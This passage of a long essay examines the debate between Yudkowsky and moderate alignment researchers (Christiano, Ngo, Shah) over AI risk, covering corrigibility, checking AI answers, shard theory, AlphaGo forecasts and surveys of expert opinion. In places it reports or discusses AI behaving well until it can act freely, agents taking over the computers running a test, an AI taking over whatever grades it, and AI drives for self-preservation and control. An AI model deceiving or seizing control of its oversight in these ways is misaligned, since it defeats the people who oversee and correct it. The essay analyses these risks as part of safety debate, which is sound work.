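Kosoy had placed Yudkowsky among people who hope to solve alignment on paper. In a comment on Kosoy's review, Yudkowsky said he didn't believe in paper solutions either. He thought that guessing the answer was impossibly hard even with the help of "some safe weak lesser tries", and that humanity should back off and make people more intelligent before going any further. So he allows for experiments but thinks they won't be enough. Kosoy took a middle view, that experiments are valuable but researchers lack a theory for extrapolating from the results.

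Christiano was more specific about deception. Yudkowsky had argued that some problems won't show up early, because an AI may behave well on purpose until it can act freely. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance. He argued that if they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems, and if they don't, it hardly matters which others they would have missed.

### A missing formula and an unchecked answer

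MIRI had looked for a coherent formula for corrigibility and not found one. Christiano says this "is not much evidence that corrigibility is 'unworkable'" because society has spent very little effort on the problem, and he thinks MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields solve routinely.

A failed search is stronger evidence that nothing is there when the searcher is better. Suppose you start with even odds that a formula exists. If MIRI had an 80% chance of finding an existing formula, their failure should raise your probability that there isn't one from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If they had a 10% chance, it should rise only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 53%.

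The pessimists have an argument besides the failed search. The arithmetic of the shutdown button helps to explain why the attempts failed, and Christiano's remark doesn't address it. Kosoy is optimistic about solving other problems that MIRI failed to solve, but pessimistic about formalising corrigibility. Christiano says that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and that we might well fail even if it's easy.

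Christiano hopes AI systems will do much of the alignment research, so it matters whether people can check their answers. Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't tell whether the results were good. Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in practically every area of research and development, checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with it. For example, you might need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but if somebody suggests 83 and 97, you can check in a few seconds.

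Kosoy agrees that checking is easier and says Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge it, but expects major trouble in making any foolproof method that relies on checking. One of Christiano's ideas is to split a large piece of reasoning into small steps, so that a human checks each step and an AI has less room to trick anyone. This works for formal proofs, in which every step follows fixed rules, but Kosoy doesn't think most reasoning is like that. To follow a complicated informal argument, you may have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, and you can't learn that from one small piece.

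Christiano argues from experience in research and development that checking a proposal is easier than producing one, but the person who wrote the proposal there usually wants it to work. Checking a bridge design would take longer if the engineer wanted the bridge to fall down. It might still take less time than designing a bridge, so this difference weakens his point without reversing it.

### Who lacks the background?

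In several of his disagreements, Christiano suggests that Yudkowsky is the one who lacks background knowledge. Yudkowsky makes many claims about how research works and what sort of progress it is naive to expect, but Christiano doesn't think they come from knowing the history of science, from familiarity with healthy academic disciplines, or from research experience. As evidence he cites two of Yudkowsky's forecasts. One was that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012. The other was that real AI would probably come from a small group and not a large industry. Kosoy called the first one "incredibly biased". Two wrong forecasts aren't many, but Christiano chose them because he knew of no others more relevant to how science works.

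He makes the same complaint about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. He says Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about it "while being mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". Christiano also thinks interpretability is hard and that many people are too hopeful about it. He might have sympathised with moderate doubts, but Yudkowsky's were confident and seemed to come from general intuitions. Yudkowsky also prefers seizing a decisive advantage to ordinary political persuasion, which Christiano says would require extreme confidence about details of policy. Christiano thinks someone who knew much more about government than he does might be entitled to that confidence, but Yudkowsky doesn't seem to him to know that much.

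Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is mistaken about what it takes to show that a line of research will fail. Yudkowsky often objects to one way of carrying out an idea, such as a particular use of interpretability in training. But future researchers can choose how to carry it out, and the idea succeeds if any way works, so an objection rules it out only if it defeats every way. Christiano points out that Yudkowsky does reason like this about a future AI looking for ways to cause trouble, and readily assumes that it will find one.

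Where Yudkowsky saw inventors of perpetual motion machines, Christiano sees researchers who haven't finished trying.

The reversed charge is easier to check and fix than the original. Someone who doesn't know the interpretability literature can read it, and anyone can test him on it, whereas Yudkowsky couldn't say which exercises would give Ngo what he lacked. Research experience is harder to acquire quickly. But even if Yudkowsky knows little about interpretability, he could be right that it won't be ready in time, just as Ngo could lack a deep concept and still be right about theorem-provers.

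Christiano's last disagreement is with Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else could have written his list. Christiano thinks the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, and collects points people had already made. In his view, other researchers had no particular reason to write one. He also thinks the choice of which ideas are important reflects Yudkowsky's own interests, so it isn't surprising that nobody else made the same choice.

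He adds that people were making more careful arguments elsewhere. His example is a report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell you what it knows when you can't check for yourself. He says it describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the 20 or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, with about half of them overlapping. In a footnote he gives ten from memory:

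- If you define a goal by what the sensors show, an AI can meet it by tampering with the sensors. You ask for a safe house and get a picture of one.
- If you train an AI to predict human judgements, it will eventually learn people's mistakes and repeat them in places where they are disastrous.
- If you reward an AI for answering quickly, in the hope of keeping it honest, it may do best by quickly searching for another program that answers slowly.

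The report came out in December 2021, six months before "AGI Ruin", so it is decent evidence against the idea that only one person could see such problems unprompted. The lists differ, and Yudkowsky could say that the half missing from the report contains the points that matter, but Christiano says the half Yudkowsky left out is if anything more important. Kosoy thought Yudkowsky's claim to be humanity's only such researcher was "quite overstated". Christiano conceded in the comments that Yudkowsky's list had a rhetorical and educational effect that other people's writing, including his own, didn't have.

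Christiano ends by asking what Yudkowsky's intuitions rest on. If the last 20 years strongly supported them, they should help Yudkowsky predict things better than people who don't share them, and Christiano offers to compete on any questions Yudkowsky likes. The intuitions could instead rest on argument. Two mathematicians may have opposite hunches about a theorem, both formed by years of proving similar ones, and they settle the matter by trying to prove it. In that case Yudkowsky should publish his arguments so that people can criticize them, which Christiano says he mostly hadn't done. Christiano also doubts that Yudkowsky could pass the paraphrase test, which means stating an opponent's view well enough that the opponent accepts it.

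### The draft that had clicked for ten people

One commenter said they had written a private list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin". Yudkowsky asked why it was private, and said people with objections should publish them, especially if they thought they had solutions. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, published his objections in response.

Turner had become more optimistic after reading Yudkowsky's list, because it contained no new kind of obstacle. One item was that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to make a mind care about particular things in the world rather than its own sensations. Turner answered that the human genome does this all the time. It can't encode a dog or a friend in a baby's brain, and it works with fairly crude rewards, but people still grow up caring about both, and they continue to care after learning that everything is made of atoms.

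He called his theory of how this happens shard theory. A reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, so values form around things a person could already think about. On this account, evolution couldn't have made people value spreading their genes, because their ancestors weren't thinking about that when they enjoyed a meal.

Turner hadn't published the theory. His draft wasn't good enough to pull people out of their "current misframings of alignment", and he guessed that it had "clicked for 10 people". He said most readers were confused by a miscommunication, stopped before the important parts and took it for another speculative theory. He didn't know how to convince them that it was urgent.

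Yudkowsky had said almost the same thing to Ngo nine months earlier. Each man had an insight about minds that he thought changed the whole problem, and each had trouble explaining it, but their insights led them to opposite conclusions. At least one of them was mistaken about how much his insight showed, so feeling that you have a deep idea others can't grasp isn't a reliable sign that the idea is right.

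Another commenter gave Turner a good answer, arguing that humans show a mind can come to care about things in the outside world, and even predictably care about certain kinds of things, but not that a designer can choose which things. Alignment requires that choice. Turner replied that he was confused about why the difference mattered so much, and tried to restate the point in his own words to check his understanding.

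Quintin Pope, who worked on shard theory with Turner, went further and said Yudkowsky was using "a deeply mistaken framing" of how values arise in learning systems. Pope had read the list and thought he understood it pretty well. He hadn't written out his objections one by one because he didn't expect it to be useful, and Yudkowsky might have thought the same about explaining his own views to Pope.

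Others in the thread thought Yudkowsky was partly to blame for the private lists. They argued that people will keep their objections to themselves if a community's leader writes a long, angry post saying that other people can't do original work. Yudkowsky suspected that people feared pushback from others as well as from him. Judging by these comments, his 2007 warning about sounding condescending was correct.

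### The AlphaGo quarrel

Christiano had lost patience with Yudkowsky before, in September 2021, over AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo as an example of the sudden jumps he expected from AI, which he thought Christiano's view made unlikely. Christiano said AlphaGo hadn't particularly surprised him.

Christiano tried to measure the jump. By his figures, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on Elo, a scale of playing strength. A later version, AlphaZero, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of ordinary progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Better hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and the real gain was probably smaller than the figures suggested. At first he was prepared to accept a lead of about five years, but his best guess ended up being ten,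 which he admitted was "just a lot bigger than 5". Yudkowsky had suspected him of choosing a scale that made past progress look smooth, and Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014.

But Christiano didn't think a jump in Go was much evidence about AGI. Hardly anyone had been investing in Go, so a serious effort could make fast progress. As a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it, the easy gains disappear and progress gets steadier. He thought AI was already turning into an industry like that. Yudkowsky said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different", and that if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he wouldn't be so much more worried about it. Christiano accepted this as an answer, but wished it came with a prediction people could check before the end of the world. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking someone to forecast global warming from its effects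 in the time of *Homo erectus*.

Steady progress in Christiano's sense can be fast. Kosoy notes that Christiano once modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², in which the growth rate is the square of the level already reached. One solution is x = 1 / (10 − t), with t in years, which rises without any jumps. It takes five years to double from 0.1 to 0.2. After nine years x has reached 1, and it doubles again in six months. During the tenth year it grows towards infinity, or at least until the model stops making sense.

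Christiano was most annoyed that Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo in his own favour. He said he kept offering bets largely because Yudkowsky kept saying that "people like Paul get surprised by reality", which he thought was nonsense. He thought that if Yudkowsky knew where Christiano's view would fail next, he should say where. They eventually made one bet, on a mathematics competition.

Some of Yudkowsky's evidence about AlphaGo also looked weak. He recalled that superforecasters had given it a 20% chance of beating Lee. Readers checked two public forecasting sites and found estimates of about 65% just before the match. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant superforecasters in particular, not everyone on those sites, and that he had bet his own money at the time. Another reader pointed out that forecasts had jumped a few weeks earlier, on the news that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, so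 the surprise came from that news rather than from the match against Lee. In a post written during the match, Yudkowsky (2016) drew lessons from AlphaGo's early wins, then added a note that its loss in the fourth game had surprised him and partly invalidated those lessons.

People also disagree about MIRI's reaction. One commenter remembered everyone around MIRI expecting AI to win at Go in the 2020s or 2030s, and attributed this to their interest in abstract reasoning about infinities and lack of interest in the best working programs. Someone who had been in MIRI's office that week remembered the mood as "What Was Foretold".

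A defender of Yudkowsky later argued that he was right not to offer short-term predictions, because the path of AI development is much harder to predict than where it ends up. Someone could have used physics to predict that people would one day send a probe to the Moon, without being able to predict what rockets would look like in five years. The defender said Christiano was the one claiming to know the path, so he should list his predictions, and Yudkowsky would bet against the whole set. Turner wasn't satisfied, because he could derive expectations from his own theory. He said he had once abandoned it on the spot because of a piece of data, until he realised he had the data the wrong way round.

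The point about rockets is sound. But if Yudkowsky's theory is only about where AI development ends up, he can't claim AlphaGo as a success for it, because AlphaGo was part of how AI development gets there.

### Does uncertainty favour anyone?

Kosoy sorted Christiano's disagreements into three groups: how suddenly AI will advance, whether alignment methods built on current machine learning can work, and what kind of argument should persuade people. On the third, Kosoy was "quite sympathetic" to Christiano and agreed that Yudkowsky makes many confident claims with only vague support. Kosoy thought people on Christiano's side were often overconfident too, usually in the other direction, but that Christiano was less so than most.

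Kosoy also thought Christiano had left one of Yudkowsky's best arguments unanswered. An important oversight in a rocket's design is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it use less fuel. Likewise, only a small share of possible futures are good, so the less we understand, the less likely we are to reach one. Given this argument, Yudkowsky could accept that his reasoning is sloppy and remain almost as worried.

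Christiano does begin to reply elsewhere in the list, where he says that hopes for alignment can be "disjunctive", meaning that only one of them has to come true. If three methods each have an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%. If one method has three parts that must all work, and each has an independent 70% chance of working, the chance that the method works is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%. A rocket is like the second case, but alignment research as a whole might be more like the first, unless some difficulty makes every method fail, as the pessimists believe.

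### What Christiano thinks now

Christiano worked on AI safety for the US government from 2024 to 2026 and published little in those years. OpenAI, where he had led alignment research until 2021, then appointed him to the board of its nonprofit foundation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He had become much more worried. In his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), written that September, he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

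By November his estimate for the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, as he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. Patel had introduced an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, by describing Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In lectures that November, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make an AI takeover about as likely as not.

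Christiano's reasons for this concern how AI is developing, though a pessimist could take it as a sign that he had finally grasped the missing concepts. AI may soon automate AI research and speed up its own development enormously. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and recent incidents suggest that this can lead agents to undermine human control. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test. Christiano told Patel that he is generally happy with his old predictions, and that his most obvious mistake was about speed.

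Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that an AI with a hard enough task may do best by taking over whatever grades it, and that this follows for "Yudkowsky-style reasons". He also says that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. If so, Christiano already had the ideas and changed his mind about how soon he would need them.

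Christiano still doesn't share Yudkowsky's near certainty. He still hopes AI systems will work out how to align their successors, although he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence. The two are closer than they were on what to do next. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models from being stolen, while Yudkowsky wants them to stop until there are smarter people to do the work.

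## Did the moderates understand the argument they rejected?

If Mowshowitz is right about Christiano, the pessimists' second premise, that the moderates lack certain concepts, is wrong about at least one of them. It could still be right about Ngo or Shah, so it makes sense to check each person separately. One way is the paraphrase test, in which your opponent judges your summary of their view. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version, the Ideological Turing Test (ITT). You answer questions as if you held the other view, and judges try to tell you apart from people who do hold it.

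In the 2021 conversations, the opponent judged each summary, knew who had written it, and could reject it for its emphasis alone. There was also no official statement of Yudkowsky's view to compare a summary with. When he published *AGI Ruin* the next year, he called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Readers disagreed about which point he should address first, and he hadn't found a good way to satisfy them all.

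### Guessing Yudkowsky's next argument

Yudkowsky twice asked Ngo to guess what he was about to say. On 5 September 2021, they were discussing why an AI that solves scientific problems would be more dangerous than one that only proves theorems. Ngo guessed it was because people have to understand and judge a scientific solution, while a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky said that was one factor and asked if Ngo wanted to try for the other big one. Ngo suggested that science requires a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted this as "one way of stating it", although he would have talked about making up hypotheses. He then added a third factor that Ngo hadn't mentioned, planning experiments.

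Ngo did worse on 8 September, after asking about a non-consequentialist planning system. He predicted Yudkowsky would argue that an AI trained on people's feedback about its plans may learn to make plans that get good feedback but aren't necessarily good. Yudkowsky restated this argument in his own terms, then set it aside and answered that the question contradicted itself. This is probably the best evidence in the logs that Ngo was missing something.

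Ngo seems to have caught up quickly, though. When Yudkowsky gave his answer after lunch, Ngo recognised it as a good example of what Yudkowsky had been trying to explain that morning. Ngo then came up with the planner that considers only hypothetical problems, which Yudkowsky agreed was coherent.

Ngo also predicted, unprompted, that Yudkowsky would find two of his suggested pivotal acts "not pivotal enough". One was to monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. The second was to produce evidence of the danger that would scare world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky rejected both. He thought the first was either politically impossible or too weak, much as Ngo had predicted. He objected to the second because he thought an AI would need superhuman skill at manipulating people to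 be that persuasive, and that this was about the worst skill to try to align.

Soares stepped in once because he thought Ngo might have misread Yudkowsky's claims as being only about AI at the limit of its abilities. He asked Ngo for a paraphrase. Ngo wrote that, on Yudkowsky's view, an AI that can do very difficult tasks will need to search through many options in a general and flexible way, so keeping the search within a particular region will be very difficult. Yudkowsky objected to "will need to", because he thinks very little is strictly necessary in the design of minds. But Soares said the summary "seemed good to me", and concluded that Ngo probably hadn't misread the claims in that way.

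### A dozen corrections

Ngo also summarized the first two sessions, and Yudkowsky made about a dozen corrections to the summaries. Several were about certainty. Ngo had written that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky wanted this to say that they aren't on course to be good enough, because the original sounded to him like lying down and dying. Ngo had also written that, in Yudkowsky's view, no training method would make an AI spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky limited this to the training methods people will come up with first, before somebody else destroys the world.

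Other corrections were about emphasis. Besides the complaint about consequentialism as "the" core concept, Yudkowsky objected when Ngo called the outcome pump a particularly helpful thought experiment. He changed the description to "attempted explanatory", since he didn't think most readers had understood it. He was puzzled that Ngo kept treating whatever Yudkowsky happened to mention as the key idea, and linked this to "a deeper failure of many EAs to pass the MIRI ITT".

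He offered two explanations for the failure and admitted that both were uncharitable. The first is that people may find it comfortable to think of MIRI as a group of weirdos obsessed with an unimpressive concept. The second is that they may find it comfortable to think their opponent overrates an idea, because then they only have to listen politely while the opponent tries to persuade them. It is less flattering to suppose that the opponent considers the idea a side issue and is discussing it only because they are stuck on it.

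Ngo gave a more ordinary explanation. He had emphasised the outcome pump because it was similar to Yudkowsky's own time-travel story, which Yudkowsky had described as a key moment in his understanding, but was easier to explain. He had emphasised consequentialism because it kept coming up. An attentive listener could easily make both mistakes, because people tend to spend the most time on what they think is most important.

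Soares thought that Ngo probably understood what Yudkowsky meant about certainty. He suggested that Yudkowsky should say so and admit that "you can't" is reasonable shorthand for "we aren't on course to have the time". In return, he thought, Ngo could acknowledge that the difference between the two phrases was important. But Soares thought Ngo had probably made one mistake about the argument itself. Ngo seemed to think that an AI would become more consequentialist largely by reflecting on ideas such as utility functions, whereas Yudkowsky thought that knowing about utility functions made very little difference to how effective humans are.

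Ngo did misunderstand some things, but most of the corrections don't suggest that he lacked a deep concept. Someone can understand a concept and still be wrong about how important another person thinks it is.

### Could Yudkowsky paraphrase the moderates?

On the first day, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarise Ngo's position. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure he could do so "in a non-straw way". He saw a huge distance between proving theorems and solving alignment, and couldn't explain well why Ngo thought discussing one would tell them much about the other. Ngo explained that he saw alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem, and had chosen theorem-proving as a clearer case of solving scientific problems.

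At the end of the second session, Soares said he wanted Yudkowsky to understand Ngo's criticism about abstractions well enough to paraphrase it to Ngo's satisfaction. Yudkowsky tried at the start of the third session. He said Ngo's sense was that Yudkowsky was wrong about self-improvement and consequentialism "in a related way", and Ngo answered "Right." This paraphrase identified the criticism but didn't say what the related mistake was, so the test was fairly easy to pass. When Soares suggested later that day that Ngo and Yudkowsky paraphrase each other, they changed the subject.

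Yudkowsky had acknowledged the same problem in his own reading of Christiano. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) criticised a plan for building an aligned AI in stages. In each stage, a person works with several copies of an AI to solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and the developers train a new AI to do what the whole team did. The next stage uses the new AI. Yudkowsky couldn't see a way to fill in the details so that every part of the scheme would work together. He warned readers that he didn't claim to be able to pass "Paul's ITT" (Ideological Turing Test), and that he might be criticising a straw version of the plan.

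Christiano replied that the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, but not with his description of Christiano's own beliefs. He said he didn't understand exactly how hard Yudkowsky expected these problems to be. His impression was about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, but he had no clear sense of why Yudkowsky thought so. The two could describe the obstacles in terms they both accepted, but neither could explain the other's overall judgement.

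A pessimist could say, with some truth, that the moderates are harder to paraphrase because their views are vaguer. Ngo had said he was uncertain over a broad range of possibilities. But Christiano had published a specific plan, and Yudkowsky wasn't confident he had understood that either.

### Shah's summary

Rohin Shah made the most careful attempt to summarise the debate. On 6 November 2021 he emailed a draft for his *Alignment Newsletter* to Yudkowsky and Ngo and asked whether he had misrepresented them. Shah and Yudkowsky, in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, published the draft together with the replies. It set out Yudkowsky's argument in four steps:

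1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either the world ends, or someone uses an AI to perform a pivotal act first.
2. In both cases, the AI has to produce plans that change the world drastically. The simplest way to get such plans is consequentialist reasoning, which forecasts outcomes and looks for ways around obstacles.
3. Developers select AI systems for impressive results, which will eventually produce this kind of reasoning without determining what goals it serves. Most goals give an AI reasons to survive and gain power, which would lead to human extinction.
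4. None of the solutions that people have suggested seem to prevent this.

Yudkowsky objected to four passages in Shah's draft. He asked Shah not to call the argument his "main" one, because he had fitted it to Ngo's questions. He suggested saying that catastrophe would follow "by default" rather than "unless we find a way to constrain the goals", because the latter ruled out other kinds of solution. Shah had also written that Yudkowsky found it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could do alignment research better than humans. Yudkowsky said this was "just not plausible", because work that powerful is dangerous however the AI does it. Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky had counted something similar among the more plausible miracles. Yudkowsky also denied that an AI that only describes its plans would be even a small improvement if people were going to use those plans to save the world.

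The last two corrections do concern the content of the argument. If you think an AI is dangerous because of how it works, you may hope to build one that works more safely, but this hope makes much less sense if the danger is in what the AI accomplishes. Shah's draft made Yudkowsky sound more open to safer designs than he was.

But Ngo also corrected Shah's account of Ngo's views in three places. He didn't like the term "narrow AI", because he had meant any system without world-destroying intelligence and agency, and some of these could be quite general. He changed a description of systems that make plans with certain properties. He also disagreed that narrow AI couldn't destroy the world because people wouldn't carry out a plan to do so. He thought plenty of people would. Nobody thinks Shah lacked the concepts to understand a fellow moderate, so three or four corrections to a first draft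 may just be normal.

Shah (2022) published the revised summary in January, having changed all four passages that Yudkowsky had criticised. In the opinion below it, he expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will build AI systems that produce such plans. He gave three reasons for still being more optimistic. Some methods raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, without solving it, perhaps far enough for people to get a pivotal act out of the AI first. The AI's reasoning might be aimed at a good enough goal without much alignment work. And people might coordinate to avoid the riskiest projects.

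Shah suspected that he and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how AI would develop. He expected a system's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until it could make the plans Yudkowsky worries about, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Studying the concept of consequentialism can't show which of them is right, and Shah clearly understood it well enough to explain where they differed.

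Shah once said he didn't understand a pessimist principle, Yudkowsky's belief that any consistent story about how an AI works will be less optimistic than one you get by freely combining the properties you want. Suppose you hope for an AI that "just helps humans". When someone asks how powerful it is, you imagine it handing over instructions for building nanotechnology. When someone asks how safe it is, you imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. You can believe both answers only because you never ask whether one machine could be both that powerful and that safe. Shah replied, "I do not in fact understand why that is true" for any consistent reasonable story.

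People discussed this exchange in the question session that MIRI organised in March 2022. One commenter defended the principle as a general truth about engineering, and wanted either the whole field to learn it or someone to clear up the commenter's own confusion. After some discussion, the person who had brought up the exchange said the disagreement was about how relevant the principle was, not whether it was true in the abstract. That person still thought it mattered a great deal, because one property left free to vary could let you believe the chance of doom was 5% when it was really 100%.

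Another commenter, apparently Shah, disputed that moderates leave it to Yudkowsky to find the flaws in their proposals. He said he tried to break the proposals himself and disagreed with Yudkowsky about what was wrong with them. He usually didn't ask Yudkowsky because he didn't expect a useful answer.

### People who had worked with MIRI

Christiano learned some of the pessimists' ideas by helping to develop them. He and Yudkowsky, with others, wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which is about programs that can read each other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose a program cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will both find a proof and cooperate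 instead of waiting for each other forever.

Christiano later doubted that early AI systems would cooperate against people in this way. He had helped prove the theorems about the idea, so it would be strange to attribute his doubt to not understanding it.

Some of the points Christiano accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* could have come from a pessimist. He says that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward. A sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal might do well in training because this preserves its influence over the world. He also says that an AI is more likely to learn an accurate model of the world than a habit of "generally being nice". Even if developers trained it on examples of what a nice person would do, it would probably learn eventually to imitate whatever physical process produced them. The examples would also contain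 mistakes, and training would reward the AI for predicting those mistakes.

Christiano applies what he has learned to a new case when he works out how an AI trained on niceness could fail to become nice. Yudkowsky might suspect him of repeating lessons, like Feynman's students, but those students couldn't apply theirs this way. Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that you shouldn't respond to bad odds by assuming that one particular hopeful thing is true, and adds that even if alignment turns out to be easy, you would probably have guessed wrongly about what makes it easy.

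Some former MIRI employees are also less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky. Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before moving to the AI company Anthropic, was lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The paper introduced the now-standard term "mesa-optimizer", which Yudkowsky later used in arguing against Christiano. Buck Shlegeris left MIRI and went on to run Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to escape human control. Both men had far more chance than most people to have the ideas explained in person, though someone can work at MIRI for years without absorbing everything Yudkowsky knows.

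Critics less close to MIRI do sometimes misunderstand Yudkowsky. In April 2026, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* went through Yudkowsky's list and rejected many of its points. A reader said the author had misunderstood the item about getting an AI to care about things in the world and not just its own sensory data. The author denied this, but agreed that the section argued against a strawman and removed it. Another commenter said they had spent a lot of time on MIRI's writing and would have made bad predictions by deferring to their understanding of it.

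### The poll at DeepMind

In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with all 43 points in Yudkowsky's list and published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. All eight had read the list at some point, although some rated one- or two-sentence summaries of the points instead of the original text. Their comments were anonymous.

They agreed most with nine of the points. Among these were that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training an AI for a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal internally, and that corrigibility is unnatural for a consequentialist reasoner. These are some of the ideas that moderates supposedly lack. The team disagreed most with four points:

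- Somebody has to perform a pivotal act.
- Researchers confuse themselves by switching between two approaches, building an AI that people can correct and building one that acts independently on humanity's behalf.
- Nobody knows how to train people to notice deadly problems for themselves.
- Humanity has no plan, and worlds that survive would have one by now.

These four claims are mainly about politics and other researchers, not how minds work, and you could reject all of them without misunderstanding consequentialism. The team was most divided over another 16 points, including whether AI will gain many abilities at once and whether narrow AI could be enough to save the world.

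The eight researchers noticed that they often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. One agreed that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, but not with Yudkowsky's view that everything tends towards pure consequentialism. Others marked points as mostly true but misleading. The team said it should have asked for separate scores for whether a statement was true and what it implied about risk. Someone who lacked the concepts might give low scores for truth, but these researchers seemed to disagree mostly about the implications for risk.

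One person also answered Yudkowsky's claim that a core alignment researcher has to be able to write the list unprompted, saying that they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had. But eight people are a small sample, and agreeing with a one-sentence summary is much easier than using the idea behind it. The organiser later hoped that other groups would repeat the survey, but knew of none that had.

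### What AI experts know

Many experts outside alignment research are unfamiliar with its basic ideas. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 he had emailed. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Around two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about 9% were AI safety researchers.

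Field asked respondents how well they knew several terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals tend to pursue the same means. He found that 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results. Respondents knew "the AI alignment problem" better, but a third still knew no more than the name.

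People who knew the terms were less likely to dismiss the risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, which is close to the pessimists' explanation.

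The correlations are weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Much of this correlation may come from safety researchers, who knew the terms better and were far more worried. If they made up 8% of respondents and rated themselves two points more familiar with the term than everyone else on a five-point scale, a rough calculation suggests that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried.

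People can also believe the conclusion without knowing the term for it. Most respondents didn't know what instrumental convergence was, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. And 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though this belief had almost no correlation with knowing any of the terms.

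Field also gave each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology or AI, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the reading had any effect. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who never thought anyone could learn the concepts in five minutes.

The survey supports the 2007 essay on inferential distance much better than it supports the diagnosis of the moderates. An academic who has never heard of instrumental convergence probably needs some background to understand Yudkowsky's argument. But Ngo, Christiano and Shah had known about instrumental convergence for years and used it in their own arguments. Field also didn't ask for the probability of catastrophe, so his results can't show why one person who knows all the terms puts it at 20% and another at 99%.

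A more useful survey would ask people who already work on alignment how much of the Sequences they have read and how likely they think catastrophe is. A strong correlation would still be hard to interpret, because people who find Yudkowsky convincing are more likely to keep reading him.

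## Did more explanation bring the two sides closer?

Yudkowsky had been trying to teach people his concepts for about fifteen years before he argued with Ngo, and he and his colleagues have kept trying since. If missing concepts caused the disagreement, people who learn those concepts should move towards the pessimists' view.

A failed lesson is very weak evidence for or against inferential distance as the explanation, because a listener who learned nothing still has the same gap. Surprisingly few cases are useful, meaning that someone clearly learned something, whether or not they then changed their estimate.

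### What readers took from the Sequences

The largest attempt at explanation was the Sequences. Yudkowsky thought many readers had learned a style of arguing from them but not the principles behind it. In the log of his discussion with Ngo, he gave the example that readers hadn't learned to see the same Bayesian structure "any time somebody sees a thing and changes their belief".

He had formed this impression from arguing with people, and had no test results to support it. If he was right, the Sequences failed to teach the concepts, so they aren't evidence against the diagnosis. But plenty of their readers came to share his pessimism, and on his account many of them must have done so without understanding the principles that justify it.

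### Arbital

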